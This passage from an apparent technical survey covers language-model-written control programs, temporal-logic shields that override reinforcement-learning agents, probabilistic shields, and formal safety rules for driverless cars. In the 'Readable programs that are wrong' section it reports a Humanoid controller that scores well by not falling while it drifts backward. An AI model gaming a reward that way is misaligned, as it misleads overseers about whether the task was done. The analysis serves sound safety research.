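These and similar results led many researchers to conclude that programs generalise better than networks. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the racing program transferred well because it drove slowly. They trained new networks with a reward that gave half as much weight to speed along the track.

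| Track | Original network | Program | Cautious networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 | 1:17 |
| CG Track 2 (unseen) | Crashed at 1,608 m | 1:41 | 1:48 (76% succeeded) |
| E-Road (unseen) | Crashed at 1,902 m | 1:52 | 1:54 (69% succeeded) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | Crashed at 1,688 m | 3:17 | 3:13 (all succeeded) |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | Crashed at 3,232 m | 3:20 | 2:46 (all succeeded) |

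The Aalborg results support their suspicion, since the cautious networks transferred to both unseen tracks and were faster than the program everywhere. The results from CG-Speedway-1, the easier track, support it less well. The cautious networks trained there were slower than the program, yet around a quarter of them still failed on each unseen track, so the program's success can't be due to low speed alone. The percentages also leave out networks that never learned to finish a lap on their training track (17 of 30 on CG-Speedway-1 and 11 of 15 on Aalborg).

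A second comparison used Karel, a robot in a grid world. In earlier research, the programs took only the cells next to the robot as input. One network took the whole grid, and another took only the neighboring cells but had a memory that was hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the neighboring cells plus its own last action, and trained it on grids up to 12 cells wide. On grids 100 cells wide, it scored perfectly on four of five tasks, while the programs did so on two. The programs' earlier advantage on Karel clearly came from the inputs. Results on a parking task were less conclusive. Two of 30 programs solved all 100 test positions and none of 15 networks did, but the networks solved slightly more on average (18% against 16%).

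The same researchers still think programs have a real advantage on tasks that need an algorithm with memory. They built a maze with few walls, where following the right-hand wall doesn't work. After 21 rounds, a search using a language model produced a program for breadth-first search, the textbook method for finding shortest paths, which solves mazes of any size. A network with memory averaged 0.09 out of 1 even on the small training mazes. The test favours the program, though, because breadth-first search assumes the robot can jump between distant cells.

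So programs don't always transfer better than networks. They tend to use few inputs and to be poor at exploiting the training track, but designers can give a network both properties. However, a network can't easily learn a procedure like breadth-first search from examples.

### Language models as the programmers

The 2018 methods required programs in a restricted form and a trained network for those programs to imitate. Language models write policies in ordinary Python with no network to imitate, and the finished program runs without the language model.

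In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote controllers for six Atari games. The model received a list of the objects on screen with their positions and velocities, but no demonstration and no description of how the game responds to actions. After each game, it revised the code using the score and a record of play. One Pong controller steered the paddle towards the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The next version aimed for where the ball would be five time steps later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. Reaching that version took 7 calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play. With 20 million steps, PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, scored higher than the written controllers on Pong and two other games, but still scored lower on the remaining three. The model used only 487,000 tokens (word fragments) for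 all six games together.

Programs can also perform about as well as a language model that chooses every move itself. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write policies for 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged a reward of 0.870, slightly above the 0.844 of the larger GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, though GPT-5.2 scored higher in five games and the programs in three, with eight ties. Testing GPT-5.2 in two configurations cost about $640, while running the programs cost almost nothing, although writing each one took an average of 89 rounds of revision.

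*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) provides the broadest comparison with reinforcement learning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote policies that matched or beat the best trained policy in 15 of 19 environments, including simulations of insulin dosing and motorway merging. The 15 include two grid worlds that neither approach solved. The four losses were all in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the policy sets the torque at each joint. Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write formulas for useful quantities, such as body posture, and used a random search to fit the numbers that convert them into torques. With this method, the simulated half-cheetah robot ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps.

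The comparison is unfair here too, but for a different reason. The networks start from random parameters, whereas the language model was trained on a great deal of text about the tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found Gemini reproducing a maze layout from public documentation and had to design a new maze. They defend the unequal comparison on practical grounds, since engineers are free to choose whichever method works. But a low count of practice steps is weak evidence of how well the method would do on a task unlike anything in the model's training data.

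Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closest to compilation in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*. They gave GPT-6 Astra the source code of each environment, which specifies exactly how the world responds to actions and what earns reward. As with ACAS X, the policy is produced from a model of the environment, but by a language model instead of dynamic programming. The resulting policies matched or beat trained ones on benchmarks that included StarCraft battles and grid-world navigation, with much less practice. Unlike dynamic programming, though, a language model isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the environment model. It may not be the best search method either. In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, a 2026 comparison on simple games, exhaustive search on one laptop substantially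 outperformed a coding agent (a language model that runs and tests its own code) based on GPT-5.5. The agent tried only about 540 candidate policies on average and often settled on one narrow approach.

### Readable programs that are wrong

A policy can be readable without being verifiable, or the reverse, though people often give the two as a single reason for preferring programs. A machine can check VIPER's larger trees, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that they are too deep for anyone to work through to explain their choices. The losing Pong controller had the opposite combination. Its rule, to move towards the ball, is easy to read and sounds sensible.

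Working code also doesn't indicate a good policy. Across 360 Atari games, every revision that Ahmed and colleagues obtained ran without crashing or choosing an invalid action, but 72% of the games scored lower than the best earlier game in the same run. They kept the best controller from each run because a revision could easily play worse.

A high score can mislead as well. Their controller for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, earned a return of 473, but the figure ended up 0.44 metres behind its starting point. The reward function rewards the figure for every step on which it has not fallen, and those rewards account for the entire return. A reader of the code might notice that the figure isn't going anywhere, but a proof that the program achieved a return of 400 would not reveal this, because the fault is in the reward function.

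The policies that language models wrote in these studies were tested, but nothing was proved about them. The 31-node tree for toy Pong therefore has a stronger guarantee than any of them, although it plays a far simpler game. The tree had scored perfectly over 50 games before the solver found the flaw, so even a perfect test score can miss one.

### Starting from raw images

VIPER's trees, the racing programs and the Atari controllers all receive inputs such as positions and speeds, which another component has to extract from the camera. The program usually accepts these inputs without checking them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes perception in robot programs of this kind as "trusted, not verified", and notes that errors compound over a long task. For example, if each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. It also cites a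 benchmark in which success fell sharply when the programs had to work without the ready-made parts that people had designed for them.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pixel Code Policy* that programs can control a robot from raw images, at least for one task at a time. They gave a coding agent 50 recorded demonstrations of a task. The agent wrote a program that finds the relevant features with classical techniques such as colour thresholds and template matching. The agent also fitted the robot's movements to the demonstrations and tested each draft on demonstrations it had set aside. The finished programs contain no neural network and take less than 19 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor. They succeeded 84.7% of the time on 15 real tasks, including inserting a pin into a small hole and tracking which shuffled cup hides a ball. A leading neural policy, π0.5, succeeded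 41.7% of the time after training on the same demonstrations.

In simulation the programs' lead was smaller, at 78.2% to 70.7% over 50 tasks, and the network did better on 18 of them. The network also had a harder job, because it handled all 50 tasks while each program handled one. For each program, the researchers kept the best of three candidates. Writing a program for one of the real two-armed tasks took an average of 3.8 hours and 112 million tokens, compared with 7.4 hours on one graphics processor to adapt the network. That is far more than the Atari controllers needed, but it is no longer a reason to rule out programs.

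The programs depend heavily on their demonstrations and their surroundings. When the pin task's 50 demonstrations were cut to ten, the success rate was 50%, and with one it was zero. The agent's towel-folding program relied on the towel being dark blue, so the agent had to rewrite that part for a light-blue one. It also had to write new code for a dark room with a moving lamp. Each change needed only one extra demonstration. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a similar limitation in a 153-line program that plays a tile-merging game from screenshots. The program's fixed geometry and colours tie it to one rendering of the game. A network trained on varied images may tolerate such changes without anyone anticipating them.

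Other tasks are difficult for different reasons. Lou and colleagues restricted their whole-policy programs to one-player games because playing an opponent usually requires searching ahead during the game. In the two grid worlds that neither Gemini nor reinforcement learning solved, the player is rewarded for reaching the goal only after visiting two particular squares in the right order. Once Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model about the squares, it wrote a policy that visited them, so the difficulty had been in discovering the requirement.

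Proofs are harder to get for image-based programs than for the others. A proof about the pin-insertion program would need a model of how pins, shadows and camera noise become pixels, and nobody has a precise one. Bastani and colleagues avoided the problem by giving their trees symbolic states. They argued that most verification requires a symbolic model of the world anyway. An engineer can read the pin-insertion program and trace an error to a particular line, but the evidence that it works is 19 successes in 20 trials.

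## A shield that overrides a reinforcement-learning agent

A shield lets the network choose actions and overrides it only when an action could lead to a violation of a specification, unlike the programs in the previous section, which took over every decision. Like the monitor and fallback in a Simplex arrangement, it guards an unverified component, but an algorithm works out when to intervene, using a formula and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to reinforcement learning so that the specification would hold during training as well as afterwards, since an agent that learns by trial and error makes many of its errors early.

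The running example is a hot-water tank with an inflow valve. Nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, so the agent has to learn that. Engineers know how fast water can enter and leave, and that the tank must not overflow or run dry. The shield enforces these known requirements and leaves the agent to learn how to save energy.

### Stating the rules in temporal logic

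Linear temporal logic describes what happens over a sequence of steps. X p means that p holds at the next step, and G p that p holds now and at every later step. F p means that p holds now or at some later step. p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds at every step until then. The usual symbols ∧ ("and"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then") combine these.

Take a tank smaller than the one in the paper, whose level must stay between 1 and 6. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least two steps. The specification is:

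G(1 ≤ level ≤ 6) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close) ∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open)

The middle part requires that if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it is still closed at the step after that. The last part is the same rule for opening.

This is a safety specification, meaning that any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. F(level = 6) is not one, because a tank that has failed to fill for a thousand steps might still fill later. Alshiekh and colleagues' method handles only safety specifications.

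### Solving the tank as a game

The algorithm first turns the valve rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks what the rules currently require. The small tank needs four states, because the valve can be open or closed and, in either position, can be free to change or required to stay as it is for one more step. A second automaton, the abstraction, models the environment by listing what can happen, without probabilities. In this tank, an open valve adds 0, 1 or 2 units per step and a closed one removes 0 or 1. Combining the six safe levels with the four valve states gives 24 states, plus a failure state.

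The algorithm then treats the tank as a game in which the agent sets the valve and an opponent chooses the flow. The agent wins if the level stays safe forever. To find the states from which the agent can win, the algorithm starts with all 24 and repeatedly removes any state in which every available action could lead to failure or to a removed state. It stops when no more states can be removed.

The first pass removes three states. In two of them, the valve has just opened and must stay open while the level is 5 or 6, so the level could reach 7 or 8. In the third, the valve has just closed and must stay closed while the level is 1, so the level could fall to 0. The second pass removes nothing, so the remaining 21 states are the *winning region*.

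Suppose the agent now wants to open the valve at level 4. A monitor that looks one step ahead would allow it, because the next level is at most 6. But the valve must then stay open for a second step, and the level could reach 8. The shield forbids the action because it could lead to a removed state. Opening is safe only at level 2 or below, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and closing only at 3 or above, since 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The full shield fits in a table:

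| Level | Valve closed and free to change | Valve open and free to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | Must stay open |
| 2 | Either | Must stay open |
| 3 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 4 | Must stay closed | Either |
| 5 | Must stay closed | Must close |
| 6 | Must stay closed | Must close |

The agent has a choice in only three of these twelve situations, so it has little to learn from this small tank. The tank in the paper holds 100 litres, and each setting must last three seconds. Its combined game has 602 states, and the shield forbids opening above level 93 but leaves the agent a choice across a wide range of middle levels. If the small tank's upper limit were 4 instead of 6, the algorithm would remove every state and the specification would be unrealisable, meaning that no shield could exist for it.

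The shield provably works because the algorithm builds the winning region so that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the tank in the region whatever the flow does, and the shield allows only such actions. A tank that starts in the region therefore stays there, and the agent always has an allowed action, however badly it has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction would then cause a violation.

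Both results depend on the abstraction. If a burst pipe added five units in one step, the tank would be outside the model, which counts as a win for the agent's side under the game's rules. Almost no specification would be realisable without this convention, but it limits the proof to the behaviour that the engineers listed.

### Filtering choices or correcting them

A filtering shield acts before the agent decides, by giving it a list of allowed actions. A correcting shield acts afterwards and replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The two can permit exactly the same behaviour, but a filtering shield requires an agent that can restrict its choice to the list.

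Filtering needs a learning algorithm that can handle a different list of actions at each step. Correcting works with any agent, even one that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. But it is unclear what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its chosen action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The training program can penalise the rejected action, which discourages the agent from choosing it again but doesn't guarantee that it will stop. Or it can give the rejected action the reward that the replacement earned, which doesn't discourage the agent at all. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training.

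The choice of replacement action also affects how well the agent performs. In the basic version, the shield substitutes a fixed safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) mentions other options, such as braking or taking either the least risky action or the safe action with the highest estimated reward.

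### Reward, learning speed and violations

Alshiekh and colleagues compared agents with and without shields on five small tasks, and the longer 2017 version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* adds the Atari submarine game Seaquest.

| Task | Time to compute the shield | Reward and learning speed with a shield | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with walls | Up to 2 s | Learned faster | Only without a shield |
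| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Under 2 s | Found the best route only with a ranked list of three and no penalties | Only without a shield |
| Driving round a block | 2 s | Learned faster | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end |
| Water tank | Under 1 s | Reached the same optimal policy much sooner | None with a shield |
| Pacman-style maze | Under 7 s | Cleared the maze from the first episode | None with a shield |
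| Seaquest | Not reported | No change | None with a shield |

The shields did not reduce the agents' performance on these tasks, though they did require the work of writing the model. A large penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute. On the 9×9 grid, the unshielded agent trained with this penalty never reached the maximum reward. The comparison favours the shields, though, because they contained an exact map of the walls, while the unshielded agents had to find the walls by hitting them. Some of the gain in learning speed comes from this extra information.

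More recent experiments measured the benefit of looking ahead. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, modified Seaquest so that the submarine's oxygen ran out eight times as fast. An unshielded agent had oxygen left 98% of the time during training but was inside the winning region only 74% of the time. So for about a quarter of the time, it had too little oxygen to get back to the surface, or none. It avoided running out in only 19% of episodes, while every shielded agent avoided running out in all episodes.

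The shielded agents also scored higher, averaging 224 points against 142. A cruder shield, which used the oxygen level but not the depth, averaged 377 even though it intervened more often than necessary. Minimal interference therefore doesn't always produce the best learner, although each average comes from only five runs. None of these shields protected the submarine from sharks or enemy vessels, which the oxygen rule doesn't cover.

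### What it takes to build one

For a specification that uses the whole of linear temporal logic, the worst-case time to compute a controller is doubly exponential in the formula's length. A quantity that grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n is 3 and over four billion when n is 5. Engineers therefore often use a fragment called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which takes polynomial time. A GR(1) specification has the form:

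(starting conditions ∧ G step rules ∧ GF goals) → (starting conditions ∧ G step rules ∧ GF goals)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees about the system. A step rule relates one step to the next, and GF means "again and again, forever". Unlike a pure safety specification, a GR(1) specification can require progress, such as reaching every diver in Seaquest. A shield built from it blocks actions that would put a goal permanently out of reach, but it doesn't force the agent to pursue the goal. Each state of the game is a combination of values of yes-or-no variables, so each additional variable can still double the number of states.

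Classic shields also need a finite list of states, but most physical systems have continuous positions and speeds, which engineers must divide into ranges by hand. Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have rarely used shields, even though the theory is well developed, because existing tools didn't work with their software and few researchers can write the required models. Their Python library, Tempestpy, solves the compatibility problem and automatically generates models for a family of grid worlds, but users must still supply their own models for other tasks.

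The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The shield's proof assumes that this translation is correct. In the 2017 Seaquest experiment, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield received depth, oxygen and divers directly from the emulator. A real submarine would need sensors or a trained network to supply these values, and an error in them could make the shield allow a fatal dive.

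### Numbers instead of yes-or-no conditions

*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) removes the need to divide numerical ranges by hand. Its specifications can include conditions on numbers, and an algorithm works out which finite set of cases matters. In one example, with input x and output y, the next y must exceed 9 if x is below 10, and the current y must not exceed x if x is at least 10. Suppose x is 5 and then 10, and the agent proposes y = 11 at the second step. The first input requires y to exceed 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so over whole numbers the shield must output 10.

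These shields can also pick the safe output closest to the agent's proposal, which takes about 0.17 milliseconds on average across 13 test specifications. Computing every relevant case can be slow. If engineers leave some out to save time, the shield remains safe but sometimes overrides acceptable outputs.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) compares the simpler alternatives. A list of if-then conditions can reject a bad action, but its only replacement is a default action, which may not always be available. A general-purpose solver can search for a safe replacement, but nothing guarantees that one exists when needed. Classic shields guarantee this only for discrete states. Kim and colleagues describe the time needed to compute a replacement for continuous states as an open problem.

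Control engineers have a different technique for continuous systems, the *control barrier function*. This is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. A filter accepts a command only if:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The nearer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. If a command fails the test, the filter typically substitutes the closest one that passes.

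For the warehouse robot, h can be the distance d to the line, and the condition becomes v ≤ α·d. With α = 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1.2 metres per second from 0.6 metres away, the same limit as in the condition Prebet and colleagues proved safe. For a robot with real brakes, h must also subtract the braking distance, as in h = d − v²/2b. Choosing h replaces computing a winning region, but no general method finds a good h for every system. Researchers have also chained barrier functions to enforce timed tasks, such as reaching a charging point by a deadline, and tested this in simulation. Georgescu and colleagues note that these filters depend on an accurate model of the dynamics.

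### Rules that allow some risk

A classic shield blocks any action that could ever lead to a violation, however improbable. Where some risk is unavoidable, it may block nearly everything. A probabilistic shield instead calculates the risk of taking action a in state s:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · r(s′)

Here r(s′) is the lowest achievable probability of a violation from state s′ onwards. The sum resembles the Bellman equation behind ACAS X, with the probability of a violation in place of the expected cost. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the shield allows actions whose risk is below a threshold, such as a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows only the least risky one.

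Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the risk of a whole run. If an agent takes an independent 5% risk at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields have this weakness and proves that no shield can remove it without blocking some safe policies.

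The proof uses an example like a coin toss that sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe door and a door that leads to certain disaster. The specification allows disaster with a probability of at most 0.5. A policy that takes the bad door on the left and the safe door on the right meets this limit, and so does the reverse policy. A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow both, so it must allow the bad door in each room. It therefore also allows a policy that always takes the bad door, which leads to certain disaster. The shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other one.

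A safe shield must therefore block some policies that would have been safe. Heck and colleagues first tried a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst about the agent's behaviour in situations it hasn't observed. In experiments, it was no more permissive than a classic shield. They then developed shields that start cautious and use recorded runs to allow more, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. These were much more permissive and still guaranteed safe, but they can need many recorded runs.

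In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) have the agent commit, along with its action, to a probability of staying safe after each possible outcome. The shield checks that these probabilities average at least the required level. In the coin-toss example, the agent must decide before the toss which room it will take the risk in. It could commit to 0 for the left-hand room and 1 for the right-hand room, and the shield would then allow only the safe door in the right-hand room. This removes the uncertainty about the other room, and they prove that the best policy their method permits is also the best among all safe policies.

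SC2 also supports nested requirements. In one that the researchers tested, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of always staying in states from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding harm forever. An engineer could have a person take over whenever the agent enters any other state. The guarantee also holds during training, because the software mixes each of the network's choices with a known safe choice until the result is allowed. The promise of the best reward is weaker in practice, because a network still has to find the best permitted policy. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities, although it handled a Pacman maze with over 100,000 states.

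### When the shield rewrites its specification

All these guarantees lapse when the environment does something that the model excludes. Georgescu and colleagues designed a shield that responds by repairing its specification. Their main example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The specification has two guarantees:

G(high water → X pump)

G(methane → X ¬pump)

The pump must stay off in methane because it could cause an explosion. The engineers also assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off, and the original shield has no valid action. The repair then works as follows:

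1. A checker notices that an observation contradicts an assumption, and the system pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it permits the observation. Here it can simply delete the assumption.
3. A synthesis tool tests whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are, it computes a new shield.
4. If not, the learning program weakens a guarantee, using examples of how the environment could force a violation. In the mine, the first rule becomes G(high water ∧ ¬methane → X pump), and the tool computes a shield for the new rules.

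The researchers trained agents in a simulation where the assumption held and then tested them where it didn't. Rewards are negative because they penalize pumping and high water.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Episodes that met the repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | −672 | None |
| Network with a fixed shield for both original rules | −747 | None |
| Network with a self-repairing shield | −765 | All |
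| Controller computed entirely from the repaired rules | −1,018 | All |

The last two rows compare two ways of using compiled components, both of which satisfied the same rules. Relative to the unshielded network, the self-repairing shield lost about a quarter as much reward as a compiled controller that made every decision. The fixed shield failed because it let the network's action through whenever the original rules conflicted. But passing this test means meeting the repaired specification. No controller could have met the original one once methane and high water coincided.

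Whether a self-repairing shield keeps its guarantee depends on what the repair changes. In the Seaquest test, the submarine began to use oxygen twice as fast once it had 48 units left. The repair weakened only the shield's assumption about oxygen use, not its guarantee that the submarine never runs out. The repaired shield upheld that guarantee in every test episode, while a shield that could not repair itself failed in all of them. The agent's average score still fell from 225 in training to 59 in the test.

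The guarantee survived because the researchers deliberately made the change while the submarine still had enough oxygen to surface. Under the specification, a submarine at the greatest depth needs 23 steps to surface, and the 48 units of oxygen it had left last 24 steps at the faster rate. If the change had come at 44 units, the oxygen would have lasted only 22 steps, and no repair could have saved a submarine on the sea floor. Pausing the agent for a repair would also be harder in a real flooding mine than in a simulator.

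The new shield for the mine no longer provides the original guarantee, because it permits the water to keep rising for as long as there is methane. Flooding during a methane leak no longer violates the specification. In the four-term bound on harm, the repair therefore moved this danger from "world outside the model" to "specification omits the harm".

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repair is sound, meaning that the new specification is achievable, fits what happened, and contains no assumption or guarantee stronger than the old ones. But a specification with no rules at all would also meet these conditions, as would one that kept the flooding rule and allowed the pump to run when methane was present. The researchers avoided such repairs by assuming that an explosion is worse than a flood, a judgement about the mine that isn't part of the theorem.

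Some broken assumptions also never trigger a repair. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the researchers had to assume that methane always eventually clears too, for at least two steps at a time. No finite observation can refute this assumption, because the methane might still clear later. The checker can only warn engineers that no such clearing has happened for a long time.

Engineers could forbid the repair program from weakening certain rules. But if they protected both of the mine's original rules, the program could not find a specification that can be met when methane and high water coincide, so someone would still have to decide in advance which rule to weaken.

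## Driverless cars with written safety rules

A classic shield against collisions would have to block every action on a busy highway, because a car in the middle lane with traffic on all sides cannot stop its neighbours from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that forbidding such situations would mean leaving the car in the parking lot.

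The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires a car never to cause a collision and to leave room for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. RSS is a formal version of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five plain-language rules. A car should not run into the one ahead, cut in recklessly, or assume that others will yield the right of way. It should take care where visibility is poor and avoid any accident it can without causing another. The researchers turned these rules into formulas, which serve as the specification.

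They wanted a proof because road testing cannot establish the level of safety they were aiming for. By their figures, a human driver has a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they think the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better, or one in a billion hours. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of testing is 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. The result would also depend on luck, since a car that causes a death once in a billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of completing a billion hours without one. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because a simulator can accurately predict one driving policy's accident rate and still mispredict how people would react to an odd manoeuvre that only the next policy makes.

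### The following distance

For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, RSS requires a gap of at least:

d = v_r·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car may accelerate at up to a, then it brakes at b_min or more. The front car brakes at b_max or less. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop.

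Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres. The required gap is therefore about 43 metres. The two-second rule, which Mobileye describes as the human driver's intuitive equivalent, gives 40 metres.

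The result depends heavily on what the car assumes about brakes:

| Assumption | Required gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| The values above | 43 m |
| The rear car always brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 24 m |
| The front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The front car might stop instantly | 68 m |

A cautious assumption about how hard the front car can brake reduces the road's capacity for everyone. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane moving at this speed carries about 1,500 cars an hour with 43-metre gaps and fewer than 1,000 with 68-metre gaps. A less cautious assumption weakens the guarantee, because the proof no longer applies if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

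The proof works by induction, like the one for the warehouse robot. The cars are safe as long as the gap is at least d. When the gap first falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it may not set off until the gap is safe. By the definition of d, this response cannot end in a collision if the front car stays within its assumed limit. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies to the next time it falls below d.

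The car can apply the same reasoning to each neighbour separately. Each neighbour limits how much the car may accelerate, and the car obeys the strictest limit. This works only because the researchers chose duties that don't conflict. If a front car also had a duty to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover also used for ACAS X, to prove that no collisions occur in a model of the following-distance part of RSS. It then compiled the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Monitors derived from the model measured how closely a simulated car matched it.

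RSS doesn't depend on how a car plans its route or manoeuvres, so a learned component can do the planning while the formulas limit what it may do, as in the Simplex arrangement. Mobileye says it bases its own cars' driving policy on RSS.

### A wrong speed from perception

The formula needs the front car's speed, which the rear car has to estimate from its sensors. Suppose the estimate is 24 metres per second when the true speed is 20. The formula then gives the front car a stopping distance of 36 metres instead of 25, and the required gap shrinks from 43 metres to 32. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car reacts as slowly and brakes as weakly as the formula permits, the rear car needs 11 metres more than it has. It hits the front car at about 9 metres per second, or 21 mph. The software has followed its specification and the theorem is still true, but it guarantees that a 32-metre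 gap is safe only if the front car is travelling at 24 metres per second or more.

Most errors of this size would not cause a crash, because the formula includes a margin for slow reactions and weak brakes. A rear car that holds its speed for half a second and then brakes as hard as the front car needs only 10 metres. A misread speed uses up that margin, so a crash happens only if the rear car also reacts slowly or brakes weakly enough to need it. An error in the other direction makes the ride less comfortable. If the perception system reports 16 metres per second, the required gap grows to 52 metres, and a car following at a safe 45 metres brakes unnecessarily. If the system misses the front car altogether, the software cannot apply the formula.

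Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to control sensing errors through redundancy, with at least two independent subsystems able to detect any object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a system to their one-in-a-billion target. For example, if two subsystems each make a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours.

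The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the two subsystems' errors are independent. If just one in a hundred of the first subsystem's errors has a cause that also makes the second fail, such as heavy fog or an object in an unusual position, both fail about once in 3 million hours, 300 times as often as if their errors were independent. Engineers can measure each subsystem's error rate from a modest amount of data, but they need far more to show that the two rarely fail together.

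### A second system beside a learned driver

In current designs, trained networks do most of the driving. In an *end-to-end* system, a neural network turns raw sensor data into driving commands, with no hand-written stages in between. Marco Pavone, lead researcher on autonomous vehicles at NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, said in 2025 that this approach precludes "traditional compositional design and verification". Engineers normally verify a large system by checking each part against its own specification and then checking how the parts fit together, but an end-to-end network has no such parts.

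NVIDIA's DRIVE AV system, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the CLA, runs two complete sets of driving software, or stacks. NVIDIA says an end-to-end stack does the core driving, while a parallel "classical" stack adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing as well as planning and execution. The second stack's sensing could catch errors that a safety formula relying only on the first stack's sensing would miss. However, the classical stack also has to recognise pedestrians, which today almost certainly requires trained detectors, so it is probably not compiled entirely from specifications.

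Kani doesn't explain what happens when the stacks disagree. If the classical stack always takes priority, the car brakes for every obstacle that the classical stack wrongly detects, and its driving is only as smooth as the older technology allows. If the network can sometimes override the classical stack, the guarantee depends on whatever mechanism chooses between them.

As evidence, Kani cites the CLA's result in tests by Euro NCAP, Europe's independent vehicle-safety programme, where it was the best performer of the 49 models assessed in 2025. The score combines protection in a crash with driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. It is good evidence about the whole car with a person at the wheel, but it doesn't isolate the classical stack's contribution. NVIDIA describes the same combination in the new Mercedes S-Class as ready for "L4", the level of automation at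 which a car drives itself under defined conditions without a person supervising. That use would depend much more on the classical stack, since no driver would be there to take over. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes robotaxis that similarly pair the company's Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

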